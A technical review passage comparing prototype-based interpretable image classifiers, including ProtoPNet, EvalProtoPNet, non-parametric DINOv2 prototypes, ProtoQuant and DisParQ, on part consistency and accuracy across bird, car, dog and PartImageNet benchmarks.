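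Huang and colleagues also tried a stricter stability score, which requires the boxes before and after the noise to overlap by at least 80%. With a ResNet-34, ProtoPNet's stability fell from 53.8 to 35.1 under this rule, while their own network's fell only from 72.1 to 70.4. Many of ProtoPNet's boxes had evidently moved without changing which keypoints they contained.

The consistency score also covers only parts that have a keypoint. A prototype that reliably marked the tip of a long tail would fail if the tail's keypoint lay outside the box. As with PIP-Net's purity score, prototypes on the head pass more easily because seven of the 15 keypoints lie on the head and neck.

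Zhu and colleagues add the distinctiveness score, which requires no part annotations. It draws a box $r_k(x)$ around the peak of each of the $K$ prototypes of a class and averages the overlap over all pairs of prototypes and all $N$ test photographs:

$$S_{\mathrm{dis}}=1-\frac1N\sum_x\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<l}\mathrm{IoU}\big(r_k(x),r_l(x)\big)$$

IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, as in the test of ProtoViT's locality. If two 72-pixel boxes are offset horizontally by 36 pixels, their IoU is one third. Four prototypes form six pairs, so if only those two boxes overlap, the average IoU is 0.056 and the distinctiveness is 94.4%.

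The pseudo-code in the supplement also compares each prototype with itself. Those comparisons have an IoU of 1, so they would cap the score at 80% with five prototypes per class. Zhu and colleagues report scores above 90%, so they must have left these comparisons out.

High distinctiveness is easy to reach. Boxes of 72 pixels centred on random points of a 224-pixel photograph would score about 94.5% on average. A score that high is informative only if the prototypes also fall on the bird, where the smaller area makes overlap more likely.

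None of the three scores measures locality, because they use only the position of a prototype's peak.

### EvalProtoPNet and the scores on convolutional backbones

Huang and colleagues also built their own network, which Zhu and colleagues call EvalProtoPNet. It adds two components to a revised ProtoPNet that compares features with prototypes by dot product, as TesNet does, and uses an orthogonality loss.

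The score aggregation module changes how prototypes contribute to class scores. In ProtoPNet, a prototype has negative weights for other classes, at least at first. A prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing therefore has to avoid matching the almost identical wing of a field sparrow, which pushes it away from the wing altogether. EvalProtoPNet gives each prototype a positive weight for its own class and none for the others:

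$$\text{score}_k=\sum_{j\in P_k}\frac{e^{w_j}}{\sum_{i\in P_k}e^{w_i}}\,g_j$$

Here $g_j$ is the prototype's highest similarity in the photograph, and $P_k$ is the set of prototypes of class $k$. Similar species can now have similar wing prototypes. With a DenseNet-121, prototypes had an average of 6.2 close neighbours in other classes before this change and 11.8 after it.

The other component, shallow-deep feature alignment, tries to keep each position's features tied to its own part of the image. A shallow layer has seen only a small area around each position, so its features are still local. Huang and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between every two positions in a shallow layer and do the same for the deepest layer. The alignment loss then penalizes the deep layer where the two sets of similarities differ:

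$$L_{\mathrm{align}}=\frac{1}{Z^2}\sum_{i,j}\max\big(|t^{\mathrm{deep}}_{ij}-t^{\mathrm{shallow}}_{ij}|-0.1,\;0\big)$$

$Z$ is the number of positions, and $t_{ij}$ is the similarity between positions $i$ and $j$. If a bird's head and a branch have a similarity of 0.1 in the shallow layer but 0.7 in the deep layer, the pair adds 0.5 to the sum. DINOv3's Gram anchoring also constrains these similarities, but it compares them with those from an earlier state of the network instead of an earlier layer.

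Independent evidence for the problem this loss addresses comes from *PARTICLE*, in which Saha and Maji (2023) clustered the features of a self-supervised ResNet-50. Clusters from intermediate layers formed meaningful parts, but those from the last layer did not. However, clusters from a shallow layer mostly followed colour and texture, so copying a shallow layer's similarities could make prototypes respond to plumage colour instead of body parts.

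Huang and colleagues tested the older networks and their own on CUB photographs cropped to the bird. The table gives the averages, in per cent, over five convolutional backbones pretrained on ImageNet.

| Network | Consistency (lowest to highest) | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 to 21.5 | 16.9 | 23.6 | 71.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 to 31.6 | 24.2 | 57.6 | 79.1 |
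| ProtoPool | 32.4 to 48.5 | 38.7 | 59.0 | 80.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 to 61.4 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 81.4 |
| TesNet | 46.8 to 63.1 | 54.8 | 63.4 | 83.3 |
| Revised ProtoPNet | 44.6 to 56.3 | 51.5 | 61.9 | 83.0 |
| Revised ProtoPNet with score aggregation | 50.4 to 70.0 | 62.5 | 65.4 | 84.1 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 56.5 to 72.0 | 65.9 | 69.2 | 84.7 |

EvalProtoPNet's consistency is 42 points higher than ProtoPNet's, but 27 of those points come from the revised starting network. Score aggregation adds 11 and alignment about 3. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* lists the same scores for TesNet, so they are probably copied from these results.

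Among the five older networks, higher average accuracy goes with higher average consistency, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the two are positively correlated. They also found that ProtoPNet was more accurate on classes with a larger share of consistent prototypes. They argue that a network that compares a head with a stomach will misclassify birds, but this assumes that the features at a position describe only the part shown there, which is doubtful for a transformer.

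### Prototypes as averages of patches

Five of the six methods that Zhu and colleagues compare train their prototypes by gradient descent. In the sixth, which is their own, each prototype is a running average of patch tokens. They call these prototypes non-parametric because training never adjusts them directly to reduce a loss. The method adapts *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation* (2022), which uses such prototypes to label every pixel of an image.

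Training has two stages. In the first, Zhu and colleagues leave the backbone unchanged and repeat three steps for every batch of photographs.

1. They separate the foreground from the background. Their preferred method finds the direction in which the patch tokens vary most (the first principal component) and keeps the tokens on one side of a threshold.
2. They divide the foreground patches of each class among its prototypes according to cosine similarity, giving every prototype an equal share.
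3. They move each prototype a little towards the patches assigned to it.

The equal shares in step 2 prevent one prototype from taking all the patches. For example, suppose a class has two prototypes and four patches with the cosine similarities below.

| Patch | First prototype | Second prototype | Difference | Weight on the first prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crown | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 99.9% |
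| Beak | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 94.5% |
| Wing | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4.1% |
| Tail | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.5% |

All four patches are closer to the first prototype, so a nearest-prototype rule would assign none to the second. Balanced clustering instead gives each prototype two patches and chooses the assignment with the highest total similarity. The crown and the beak would lose the most similarity by switching, so they stay with the first prototype, and the wing and the tail go to the second.

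The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm computes a soft version of this assignment. It divides every similarity by a small constant and takes the exponential, which makes every value positive. It then rescales each patch's weights to add up to 1, rescales each prototype's weights to add up to an equal share of the total, and repeats. After a few rounds, both conditions hold almost exactly. The last column of the table shows the result with a constant of 0.05, the value used in *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation*.

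Step 3 updates the prototypes $P^c$ of class $c$ as follows:

$$P^c\leftarrow\lambda P^c+(1-\lambda)\,(A^c)^\top f^c$$

$f^c$ contains the class's foreground patches, $A^c$ contains their weights, and $\lambda$ is a number just below 1. This rule is from the algorithm in Zhu and colleagues' supplement, because the main paper appears to misprint it. *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation* uses a rule of the same form, with $\lambda = 0.999$, but with the normalised average of the patches instead of their weighted sum.

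A batch contains 128 random photographs, while CUB has 200 species, so about 70% of the species in a batch appear only once. The clustering therefore usually divides a single bird into equal parts. A prototype can keep representing the same part from one photograph to the next only because slow averaging changes it gradually and because the backbone gives that part similar features in both photographs.

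Saha and Maji provide some evidence that DINO's features suit this approach. They clustered the patches of each bird photograph into seven groups and obtained recognisable parts such as the head, wing and tail. But they used the key vectors from DINO's last attention layer, not its output tokens, and clustered each photograph separately.

Equal shares also fit bodies imperfectly because body parts differ in size. With five prototypes, each must take a fifth of the foreground, even if the belly fills half of it and the beak covers only two patches. Several prototypes may then cover the belly, and one may cover both the beak and the rest of the head.

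### Tuning the backbone around fixed prototypes

In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues keep the prototypes fixed and adjust the backbone. They copy the 4th, 8th and 12th transformer blocks and insert each copy directly after its original. The copies' final weights start at zero, so at first the copies add nothing to the tokens and the backbone behaves exactly as before. Training can then change the features gradually.

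The loss combines cross-entropy with a patch-prototype contrastive loss. For a patch $z$ assigned to prototype $p^+$, the contrastive loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{PPC}}=-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot p^+/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot p^+/\tau}+\sum_{p^-}e^{z\cdot p^-/\tau}}$$

where $z$ and the prototypes have length 1 and $p^-$ runs over the other prototypes. This is the formula in *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation*, which sets $\tau$ to 0.1. The formula in the paper by Zhu and colleagues lacks the negative logarithm. This must be a misprint, because minimizing the fraction itself would push every patch away from its own prototype.

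Suppose a patch has a similarity of 0.8 with its own prototype and 0.7 with one other. The fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.13. The other prototypes include those of the same class, so the loss separates parts, such as a bird's head and wing, as well as species.

To classify a photograph, the network finds each prototype's highest cosine similarity to any patch, then combines these values for each class, using one weight per prototype. The published algorithm searches all patches, including the background, so the foreground mask affects only which patches form the prototypes. ProtoPFormer's mask also prevents its local prototypes from matching the background.

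The method has no projection step. Its explanations show the training patch most similar to each prototype, but the prototype the network uses is an average of many patches. Ma and colleagues' objection to ProtoPFormer therefore also applies, though less strongly, since an average of similar patches should lie closer to real patches than a freely trained vector would.

### The results on CUB

Besides their own method, Zhu and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, Deformable ProtoPNet, ProtoPool, TesNet and EvalProtoPNet. The backbones were DINO ViT-B, DINOv2 ViT-S and DINOv2 ViT-B, where S and B stand for small and base vision transformers. For the older methods, they also inserted the three extra blocks and froze the rest of the backbone during the main training stage. The table shows four of the methods on DINOv2 ViT-B with five prototypes per class.

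| Method | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Consistent prototypes out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88.16 | 1.30 | 13 |
| TesNet | 90.35 | 58.60 | 586 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 90.06 | 67.80 | 678 |
| Non-parametric prototypes | 90.82 | 66.40 | 664 |

The four accuracies lie within 2.7 percentage points of one another, but consistency ranges from 1.3% to 67.8%. ProtoPNet was only slightly less accurate than the others, even though almost none of its prototypes stood for a body part.

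With the same backbone, TesNet's prototypes were far more consistent than ProtoPNet's, so the backbone's features can't be the whole reason for ProtoPNet's failure. ProtoPNet's use of distance instead of the dot product may contribute, and so may its lack of a loss that separates prototypes within a class, but the methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the cause. ProtoPNet's high accuracy is easier to explain, because if every token carries some information about the whole bird, a prototype can identify the species from almost any position.

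The other three methods are close. The non-parametric prototypes beat TesNet by 0.47 points in accuracy, or about 27 of CUB's 5,794 test photographs, which is little more than chance variation. EvalProtoPNet has 14 more consistent prototypes than the non-parametric method, a difference that is also within chance variation. Neither of these two methods is clearly better on this backbone, but both are more consistent than TesNet by about eight points or more.

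Zhu and colleagues ran all the older methods themselves on the DINO and DINOv2 backbones but otherwise kept the original training settings, most of which were chosen for convolutional backbones. Settings chosen for DINO and DINOv2 might have improved ProtoPNet's prototypes.

The set-up can affect which method is more accurate on DeiT, the transformer pretrained with labels. With DeiT-S, Huang and colleagues found TesNet more accurate than ProtoPNet (80.4% against 78.1%), while Xue and colleagues found ProtoPNet more accurate (84.04% against 81.36%). Xue and colleagues used uncropped photographs and simplified the training of both methods.

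### The same prototype head on different backbones

TesNet's consistency also depends on the backbone, at 51.3% on DINO ViT-B, 67.8% on DINOv2 ViT-S and 58.6% on DINOv2 ViT-B. With ViT-B, it was 7.3 points higher on DINOv2 than on DINO. This fits the expectation that DINOv2's loss on patch tokens makes a part's features more similar across images, although DINOv2 also had more training data.

The larger DINOv2 model, however, was 9.2 points less consistent than the smaller one, possibly because a larger model puts more information about the rest of the image into each token. The deterioration of patch features that Siméoni and colleagues found is a less likely cause, because ViT-B is much smaller than the models in which they found it.

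The choice of backbone therefore changed TesNet's consistency by up to 16.5 points. A bad match between head and backbone can lower consistency far more than a better backbone can raise it. On DINOv2 ViT-B, the three better methods in the table above differ by at most 9.2 points, but including ProtoPNet raises the range to 66.5 points.

Zhu and colleagues did not include a backbone pretrained with labels, so their comparison doesn't show what self-supervision contributes. Huang and colleagues' results can partly fill this gap. The next table combines results from both papers, with accuracy and consistency in per cent. The convolutional figures are averages over the same five backbones as before.

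| Method and measure | Convolutional, with labels | DeiT-B, with labels | DINOv2 ViT-B, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, accuracy | 79.1 | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| ProtoPNet, consistency | 24.2 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| TesNet, accuracy | 83.3 | 82.9 | 90.4 |
| TesNet, consistency | 54.8 | 36.2 | 58.6 |
| EvalProtoPNet, accuracy | 84.7 | 85.0 | 90.1 |
| EvalProtoPNet, consistency | 65.9 | 51.7 | 67.8 |

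All three methods were less consistent on DeiT-B than on convolutional backbones. Switching from DeiT-B to DINOv2 raised TesNet's consistency by 22 points and EvalProtoPNet's by 16, which put both slightly above their averages on convolutional backbones. Self-supervised pretraining may therefore have reversed the drop in consistency that the change to transformers caused in these two methods.

Compared with the convolutional networks, DINOv2 raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points in all three methods, but it raised consistency by only 4 points for TesNet and 2 for EvalProtoPNet, and lowered it by 23 for ProtoPNet. TesNet was more consistent with a DenseNet-121 than with DINOv2 ViT-B, and EvalProtoPNet was more consistent with a DenseNet-161. Zhu and colleagues also used five prototypes per class instead of ten and trained only part of the backbone, so differences of a few points between the two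 papers may be unrelated to the pretraining.

These results limit Huang and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy and consistency rise together. This may be true of different heads on one backbone, but it doesn't hold when the backbone changes. Similarly, in their own results on PartImageNet, ProtoPNet was most accurate with a DenseNet-161 (83.4%), but its consistency with that backbone was the lowest of the five (10.6%).

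### Which parts of the method improve the prototypes

Zhu and colleagues also ran an ablation, testing their method without some of its components. The full method's results in the next table come from the main comparison and differ slightly from those in the ablation.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning of the backbone | 77.96 | 63.74 |
| Tuning without the contrastive loss | 90.78 | 55.61 |
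| Full method | 90.82 | 66.40 |
| No foreground extraction | 64.29 | 28.40 |

Tuning the backbone with class labels alone raised accuracy by almost 13 points and lowered consistency by 8. Adding the contrastive loss raised consistency by 11 points and barely changed accuracy. The classification loss improves the class scores but weakens the link between a prototype and a body part, and a separate loss has to restore it. This evidence is stronger than a comparison between complete networks because the prototypes and the pretraining stay the same.

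Almost all of the full method's consistency is present without tuning. Clustering the foreground tokens of an unmodified DINOv2 produces prototypes that match a single part 64% of the time, more than TesNet achieved on the same backbone after training. DINOv2's tokens evidently contain a good deal of information about parts, though ProtoPNet failed to use it.

Foreground extraction has the largest effect on consistency. Zhu and colleagues compared three extraction methods, including PaPr, which uses the feature map of a small convolutional network, and attention rollout, which ProtoPFormer uses for its mask. All values are percentages.

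| Foreground extraction | Accuracy | Consistency | Distinctiveness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.42 | 29.67 | 94.17 | 82.85 |
| PaPr with a ResNet-18 | 88.76 | 51.01 | 97.23 | 82.33 |
| Attention rollout | 90.75 | 61.90 | 92.77 | 79.97 |
| First principal component | 90.82 | 66.40 | 94.45 | 82.97 |

The supplement gives an accuracy of 88.42% without foreground extraction, while the main paper gives 64.29%. The consistency scores are similar (29.67% and 28.40%), so the two experiments probably differ in some other way, and the lower accuracy may come from a version without tuning. If the supplement's figure is correct for the tuned network, foreground extraction adds only 2.4 points of accuracy but almost 37 points of consistency.

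Extracting the foreground with the first principal component hardly changed stability or distinctiveness. Without foreground extraction, many prototypes probably represent the background, and these can be stable and far apart. The version with PaPr had the most distinctive prototypes, but they were much less consistent than those from the version with the first principal component. Showing that a method improves its prototypes therefore requires the consistency score as well as the other two.

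Part of the gain in consistency follows almost automatically from forming prototypes only from foreground patches. CUB's keypoints all lie on the bird, so a prototype that represents grass can't be consistent, and using only foreground patches prevents many such prototypes. This part of the gain doesn't show that a prototype already on the bird became more specific to one part.

### Accuracy on cars and dogs

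Zhu and colleagues report only accuracy for Stanford Cars and Stanford Dogs. The table gives their accuracies with DINOv2 backbones, in per cent. They don't label EvalProtoPNet's two versions by number of prototypes, but the order is presumably the same as for the other methods.

| Method and prototypes per class | Cars, ViT-S | Cars, ViT-B | Dogs, ViT-S | Dogs, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, 3 | 78.16 | 86.47 | 79.25 | 84.11 |
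| ProtoPNet, 5 | 79.51 | 86.75 | 79.28 | 84.90 |
| TesNet, 3 | 80.97 | 87.33 | 82.14 | 85.16 |
| TesNet, 5 | 82.55 | 87.15 | 82.01 | 87.44 |
| EvalProtoPNet, 3 | 83.40 | 91.20 | 83.68 | 87.88 |
| EvalProtoPNet, 5 | 87.09 | 91.46 | 83.80 | 88.08 |
| Non-parametric, 3 | 85.52 | 91.29 | 83.11 | 87.05 |
| Non-parametric, 5 | 86.10 | 93.63 | 83.93 | 88.59 |

The larger backbone is more accurate in every row, by 4 to 8 points on Cars and 3 to 6 on Dogs. On CUB, switching to the larger backbone made TesNet's prototypes less consistent. The non-parametric method beats EvalProtoPNet in five of the eight comparisons, and its largest lead is 2.2 points, on Cars with ViT-B and five prototypes.

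DINOv2 doesn't improve accuracy on every dataset. TesNet reached about 87% on Cars with DINOv2 ViT-B, while Huang and colleagues list accuracies of 90.3% to 92.6% for TesNet with six convolutional backbones. On CUB, TesNet with DINOv2 was about seven points above its average with convolutional backbones. The lower accuracy on Cars may be due more to the training than to the features, because Zhu and colleagues trained only the added blocks in the main stage and augmented the bird photographs but not the car photographs.

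## ProtoQuant and DisParQ: what happens when the backbone stays frozen

In Zhu and colleagues' ablation on CUB, tuning the backbone with class labels alone raised accuracy but made the prototypes less consistent. An obvious response is to freeze the backbone and train only what comes after it. ProtoS-ViT (Turbé et al., 2024) was an early example, fitting a prototype head to a frozen vision transformer. In *ProtoQuant* (2026), Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues extended the approach to convolutional backbones and to ImageNet. They do not credit ProtoS-ViT with handling either.

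*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) went further and learned the whole set of prototypes from a frozen backbone without class labels. It also compared frozen and fine-tuned backbones using the same prototype method. Three of ProtoQuant's four authors also worked on it.

### ProtoQuant's codebook

ProtoQuant's prototypes form a codebook, which is a list of vectors that all classes share. Janusz and colleagues suggest about ten vectors, or codes, per class. In the first stage of training, which uses no labels, each feature vector $z$ goes to the code with the most similar direction, and the codes then move towards their features:

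$$q(z)=\arg\max_k\cos(z,c_k),\qquad L_{\mathrm{codebook}}=\frac1N\sum_z\lVert z-c_{q(z)}\rVert^2$$

If one code receives the features (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), the loss is lowest when the code is their average, (0.8, 0.2). The procedure is therefore close to ordinary clustering, and the loss never changes the features.

The second stage trains a classifier much like PIP-Net's, except that it computes the shares at each position by multiplying the cosine similarities to the codes by a constant $\alpha$ and then applying a softmax.

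Janusz and colleagues describe the codes as grounded in the training data, which is true only in the sense that a code summarises real features. Most codes are averages that match no single patch, and ProtoQuant has no projection step. Its explanations therefore have the same limitation as those of Zhu and colleagues' averaged prototypes.

Pardyl and colleagues point out that ProtoQuant's original recipe freezes the backbone only after fine-tuning it on the target dataset. The published results on birds and cars therefore come from features already adapted using class labels. They show that prototypes can be added quickly to a trained classifier (an epoch on CUB took 11.5 seconds, compared with 22.0 for training the whole network), but not how a backbone would perform without that fine-tuning.

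The table compares ProtoQuant with the plain classifiers, with accuracy in per cent.

| Backbone | CUB, plain | CUB, ProtoQuant | Cars, plain | Cars, ProtoQuant | Dogs, plain | Dogs, ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 82.5 | 89.0 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4 | 87.6 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| DeiT-S | 86.9 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 89.8 |

On ImageNet, ProtoQuant reached 77.9% accuracy with ResNet-50, 82.9% with ConvNeXt-Large and 80.1% with ViT-B/16, which is 0.6 to 3.0 points below the plain networks.

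This accuracy depends on explanations that use many prototypes. With ConvNeXt-Tiny on CUB, the network scored 87.8% when each class could use the whole codebook, but 67.2% when each class was limited to its ten most heavily weighted codes. Further training after this pruning raised accuracy to 86.1%. Janusz and colleagues conclude that a frozen feature space spreads the information about a class over many prototypes, and that some tuning is needed to concentrate it in a few.

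### What ProtoQuant's prototypes respond to

On CUB, ProtoQuant's purity was 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's 0.46 and half of PIP-Net's published 0.93. Purity is PIP-Net's measure of how often a prototype's best matches contain the same keypoint. Janusz and colleagues argue that PIP-Net benefits from a finer feature grid, 28 by 28 instead of 7 by 7, and from tuning its backbone. When they trained PIP-Net on the coarser grid with most of the backbone frozen, its purity fell to 0.34. They changed both at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one accounts for PIP-Net's higher published purity.

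ProtoQuant did better on Sacha and colleagues' misalignment benchmark, which alters the pixels outside the marked region. With DeiT-S, the prototype's activation changed by only 0.07%, compared with 2.92% for ProtoViT, and accuracy fell by 0.35 points instead of 2.6. (The comparison table repeats the copying error for ProtoTree from the ProtoViT paper.)

But an activation that hardly changes isn't necessarily local, because a softmax can turn a large change in similarity into a small change in activation. Suppose there are only two codes, $\alpha$ is 20, and a patch has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the first code and 0.5 with the second. The first code's activation is 0.9997. If a new background lowers the patch's similarity to that code to 0.8, the activation is still 0.9975. An 11% drop in similarity has reduced the activation by only 0.2%.

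The location of the marked region doesn't depend on this scale, so it provides a separate check. With DeiT-S it changed by 20.3%, only slightly less than ProtoViT's 21.7%. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to the way current methods draw activation maps. With ConvNeXt-Tiny the location changed less than with DeiT-S (11.7%) but the activation changed more (6.8%), so neither backbone was better on both measures.

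### DisParQ: one concept for every location

ProtoQuant still needs a classifier trained on labels before its codes are useful. DisParQ replaces class labels with the backbone's own class token as the target. It reduces an image to a short list of prototypes (Pardyl and colleagues call them concepts), their positions and some details of their appearance, and is trained to rebuild the class token from this description alone.

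The standard version uses DINOv2 ViT-B and works in five steps.

1. It combines the patch tokens of the last four transformer blocks and enlarges the grid from 16 by 16 to 32 by 32, using a separate frozen network that follows the edges in the photograph.
2. It compares every location with a bank of 1,024 prototypes and selects 16 for the image.
3. It assigns each location to exactly one of those 16.
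4. It describes how each selected concept looks in this image with an attribute, a code chosen from a fixed set.
5. A small transformer, the decoder, receives the concept, attribute and position at every location and predicts the class token.

Step 2 scores prototype $n$ by its average share of the image:

$$A_{n,u}=\mathrm{softmax}_n\big(-\lVert z_u-w_n\rVert^2\big),\qquad \chi_n=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_u A_{n,u}$$

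Here $z_u$ is the feature at location $u$ of the $H$ by $W$ grid, and $w_n$ is the prototype. During training, a balancing step like the one in Zhu and colleagues' clustering encourages the network to use all prototypes about equally. Averaging seems to put small parts at a disadvantage, since a beak fills only a few of the 1,024 locations. But selecting prototypes by their highest value rather than their average made the concepts worse at separating parts.

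For step 4, suppose a prototype for wings is (1, 0) and the average feature over the wing in one photograph is (0.8, 0.6). The difference, (−0.2, 0.6), describes what is unusual about this wing. The network replaces it with the nearest entry in this concept's list. In the real network, the vector has 768 numbers, which DisParQ divides into 16 groups of 48. It picks one of 64 entries for each group, so an attribute consists of 16 choices.

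One loss trains the decoder to predict a vector with the same direction as the real class token. Other losses shape the concepts, including one that encourages neighbouring locations with similar features to share a concept. Another requires the concept maps to move with the photograph when it is turned, shifted and rescaled, a constraint that PIP-Net's agreement loss lacks. Both this loss and PIP-Net's compare versions of a single photograph, so DisParQ, like PIP-Net, relies on the backbone to keep concepts consistent across photographs.

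### How much the accuracy figures say about the concepts

Pardyl and colleagues measured accuracy with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained with labels on fixed vectors. On ImageNet, accuracy was 83.2% with DisParQ's rebuilt class tokens and 83.4% with the originals. On fine-grained datasets, the rebuilt tokens gave 89.4% on CUB (90.4% with the originals), 91.0% on Cars (93.2%), and 87.8% on Dogs (88.6%).

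These figures show that the description retains most of the information in the class token, but they are weaker evidence about the concepts because much of the information is in the attributes. On PartImageNet, removing the attributes and retraining the decoder lowered probe accuracy by 12.2 points. The 16 choices in one attribute allow $2^{96}$ combinations, and a user can't be expected to know what each combination means. With a much smaller attribute, a single choice from 64 entries, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points.

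Accuracy also barely depended on the quality of the concepts. Allowing four concepts per image instead of 16 raised probe accuracy on PartImageNet by 0.5 points but reduced the overlap between concepts and annotated parts by 15.3 points. Removing the loss that groups neighbouring locations lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and overlap by 6.9 points.

DisParQ also lacks ProtoPNet's simple sum of prototype scores, because three transformer blocks lie between its concepts and the class score. To estimate a concept's contribution, Pardyl and colleagues remove it, reassign its locations to the remaining concepts, decode the image again and record how far the class score falls. This is a reasonable test, but the estimated contributions don't sum to the class score.

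### Parts on birds and other objects

The next table shows results on CUB. All methods use frozen DINOv2 ViT-B features, except that PDiscoFormer also adjusts a few of the backbone's input vectors. Purity is measured with PIP-Net's metric, in per cent. To measure keypoint error, a linear model predicts the bird's keypoints from the centres and sizes of the concept regions. The error is the average distance between the predicted and true positions, as a percentage of the image size.

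| Method | Class labels used for the concepts | Probe accuracy (%) | Purity | Keypoint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | no | 89.4 | 54.5 | 9.36 |
| PIP-Net, label-free stage | no | 77.8 | 37.3 | 9.87 |
| ProtoQuant, label-free stage | no | 80.1 | 24.6 | 11.59 |
| PIP-Net, with classifier | yes | 88.9 | 47.0 | 10.16 |
| ProtoQuant, with classifier | yes | 84.9 | 25.2 | 12.16 |
| PDiscoFormer, 16 parts | yes | 86.8 | 40.4 | 2.87 |

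DisParQ's purity is 17 points higher than the next label-free method's, but its advantage in keypoint error is small. PDiscoFormer (Aniraj et al., 2024), which uses class labels to divide objects into a small, fixed number of parts plus background, has a much lower keypoint error. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, PDiscoFormer's error corresponds to about 6 pixels and DisParQ's to about 21.

Pardyl and colleagues attribute the gap to PDiscoFormer's background category, which concentrates its parts on the bird, and to its larger, 518-pixel-wide input images. DisParQ has to use some of its 16 concepts for sky and branches. PDiscoFormer's purity also depends on the number of parts. It was 64.3 with four or eight parts, higher than DisParQ's, and only the 16-part version scored lower.

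PartImageNet allows a more detailed test because it has outlines for 40 kinds of part. Pardyl and colleagues used several measures:

- Foreground purity assigns each concept to the object part it covers most often and gives the share of all object locations that fit this assignment. A concept that covers 60 locations on heads and 40 on bodies contributes 60 of its 100 locations.
- Part overlap matches concepts to parts one to one within each image and averages the overlap of their regions.
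- Cross-image overlap finds the single concept that best matches a part over the whole dataset. Pardyl and colleagues call it consistency, but it is a different measure from the consistency score used on CUB.

DisParQ and ProtoQuant's label-free stage scored similarly for foreground purity (81.5 and 82.1) and part overlap (35.9 and 33.7), but DisParQ scored much higher for cross-image overlap (16.3 and 7.3). Even 16.3 is low in absolute terms, partly because a bank of 1,024 concepts often splits one part among several concepts.

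Splitting parts can even raise purity scores. When Pardyl and colleagues enlarged the bank to 8,192 concepts, foreground purity rose by 4.1 points but cross-image overlap fell by 10.5, so individual concepts were purer but identified a part less reliably.

They also tested whether a concept keeps its meaning across categories. They took one annotated part and ranked the parts in all other images by how similar their concepts were to that part's concept. The top result was the same kind of part 79.7% of the time for DisParQ and 79.2% for ProtoQuant. A reference method that used only information about which parts tend to occur on the same kind of object reached 43.9%. Further down the list, DisParQ's ranking was better than ProtoQuant's, but PDiscoFormer's was better than both.

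In a crowdsourced study, 120 participants judged concepts from DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM, a concept dictionary built on a backbone trained with captions. The images came from CUB, Cars and PartImageNet. Participants rated how consistently each concept captured the same part, then chose which of four regions in a new image matched it. They rated DisParQ's concepts as the most consistent and matched them to the right region 69% of the time, compared with 60% for PIP-Net, 53% for CFM and 25% expected from guessing. The matching task tests semantic coherence fairly directly because participants had to predict where a concept would appear.

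DisParQ is a preprint, and Pardyl and colleagues trained most of the competing methods themselves. They adapted PIP-Net to frozen features, although it was designed to train the backbone too. The comparison therefore shows which method makes the best use of a frozen DINOv2, but not that DisParQ has purer prototypes than the published PIP-Net, which scored 0.93 on CUB with a tuned ConvNeXt.

None of these tests measures locality. Assigning each location to one concept gives regions that don't overlap, but Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge that the features inside a region can carry information from outside it. The attributes can then pass that information to the decoder.

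### The same prototypes on frozen and fine-tuned backbones

The clearest evidence on freezing comes from a ProtoQuant experiment in DisParQ's appendix. For each backbone, Pardyl and colleagues learned two codebooks of 2,048 codes on PartImageNet, one with the backbone's pretrained weights unchanged and one after fine-tuning the backbone on PartImageNet's class labels, as in ProtoQuant's original recipe. Codebook learning used no labels in either case.

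The table gives the results in per cent, most of them calculated from published differences. Part agreement is measured by replacing each concept with the label it covers most often, including background, and comparing the result with the annotated parts. Chance would give a score of 0.

| Backbone | Weights | Probe accuracy | Foreground purity | Part overlap | Part agreement | Cross-image overlap |
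|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-B | frozen | 85.2 | 82.1 | 33.7 | 56.3 | 7.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | fine-tuned | 89.1 | 61.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | frozen | 80.4 | 82.3 | 34.0 | 60.3 | 7.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | fine-tuned | 85.7 | 66.7 | 17.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| DeiT-S | frozen | 84.1 | 69.5 | 23.3 | 12.7 | 4.4 |
| DeiT-S | fine-tuned | 90.0 | 63.3 | 19.6 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on all three backbones, but it also removed most of the correspondence between codes and parts on the two DINOv2 models. With ViT-B, foreground purity fell by 21 points, part overlap fell from 33.7 to 9.3, and part agreement fell to chance.

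A foreground purity of 61.2 seems high for codes that no longer match parts. Fine-tuning probably made every token describe the class of the whole image. A code that covers entire photographs of one animal, including the grass, would still have a fairly high foreground purity because most of the animal is its body, but it wouldn't separate the body from the head or the animal from the grass.

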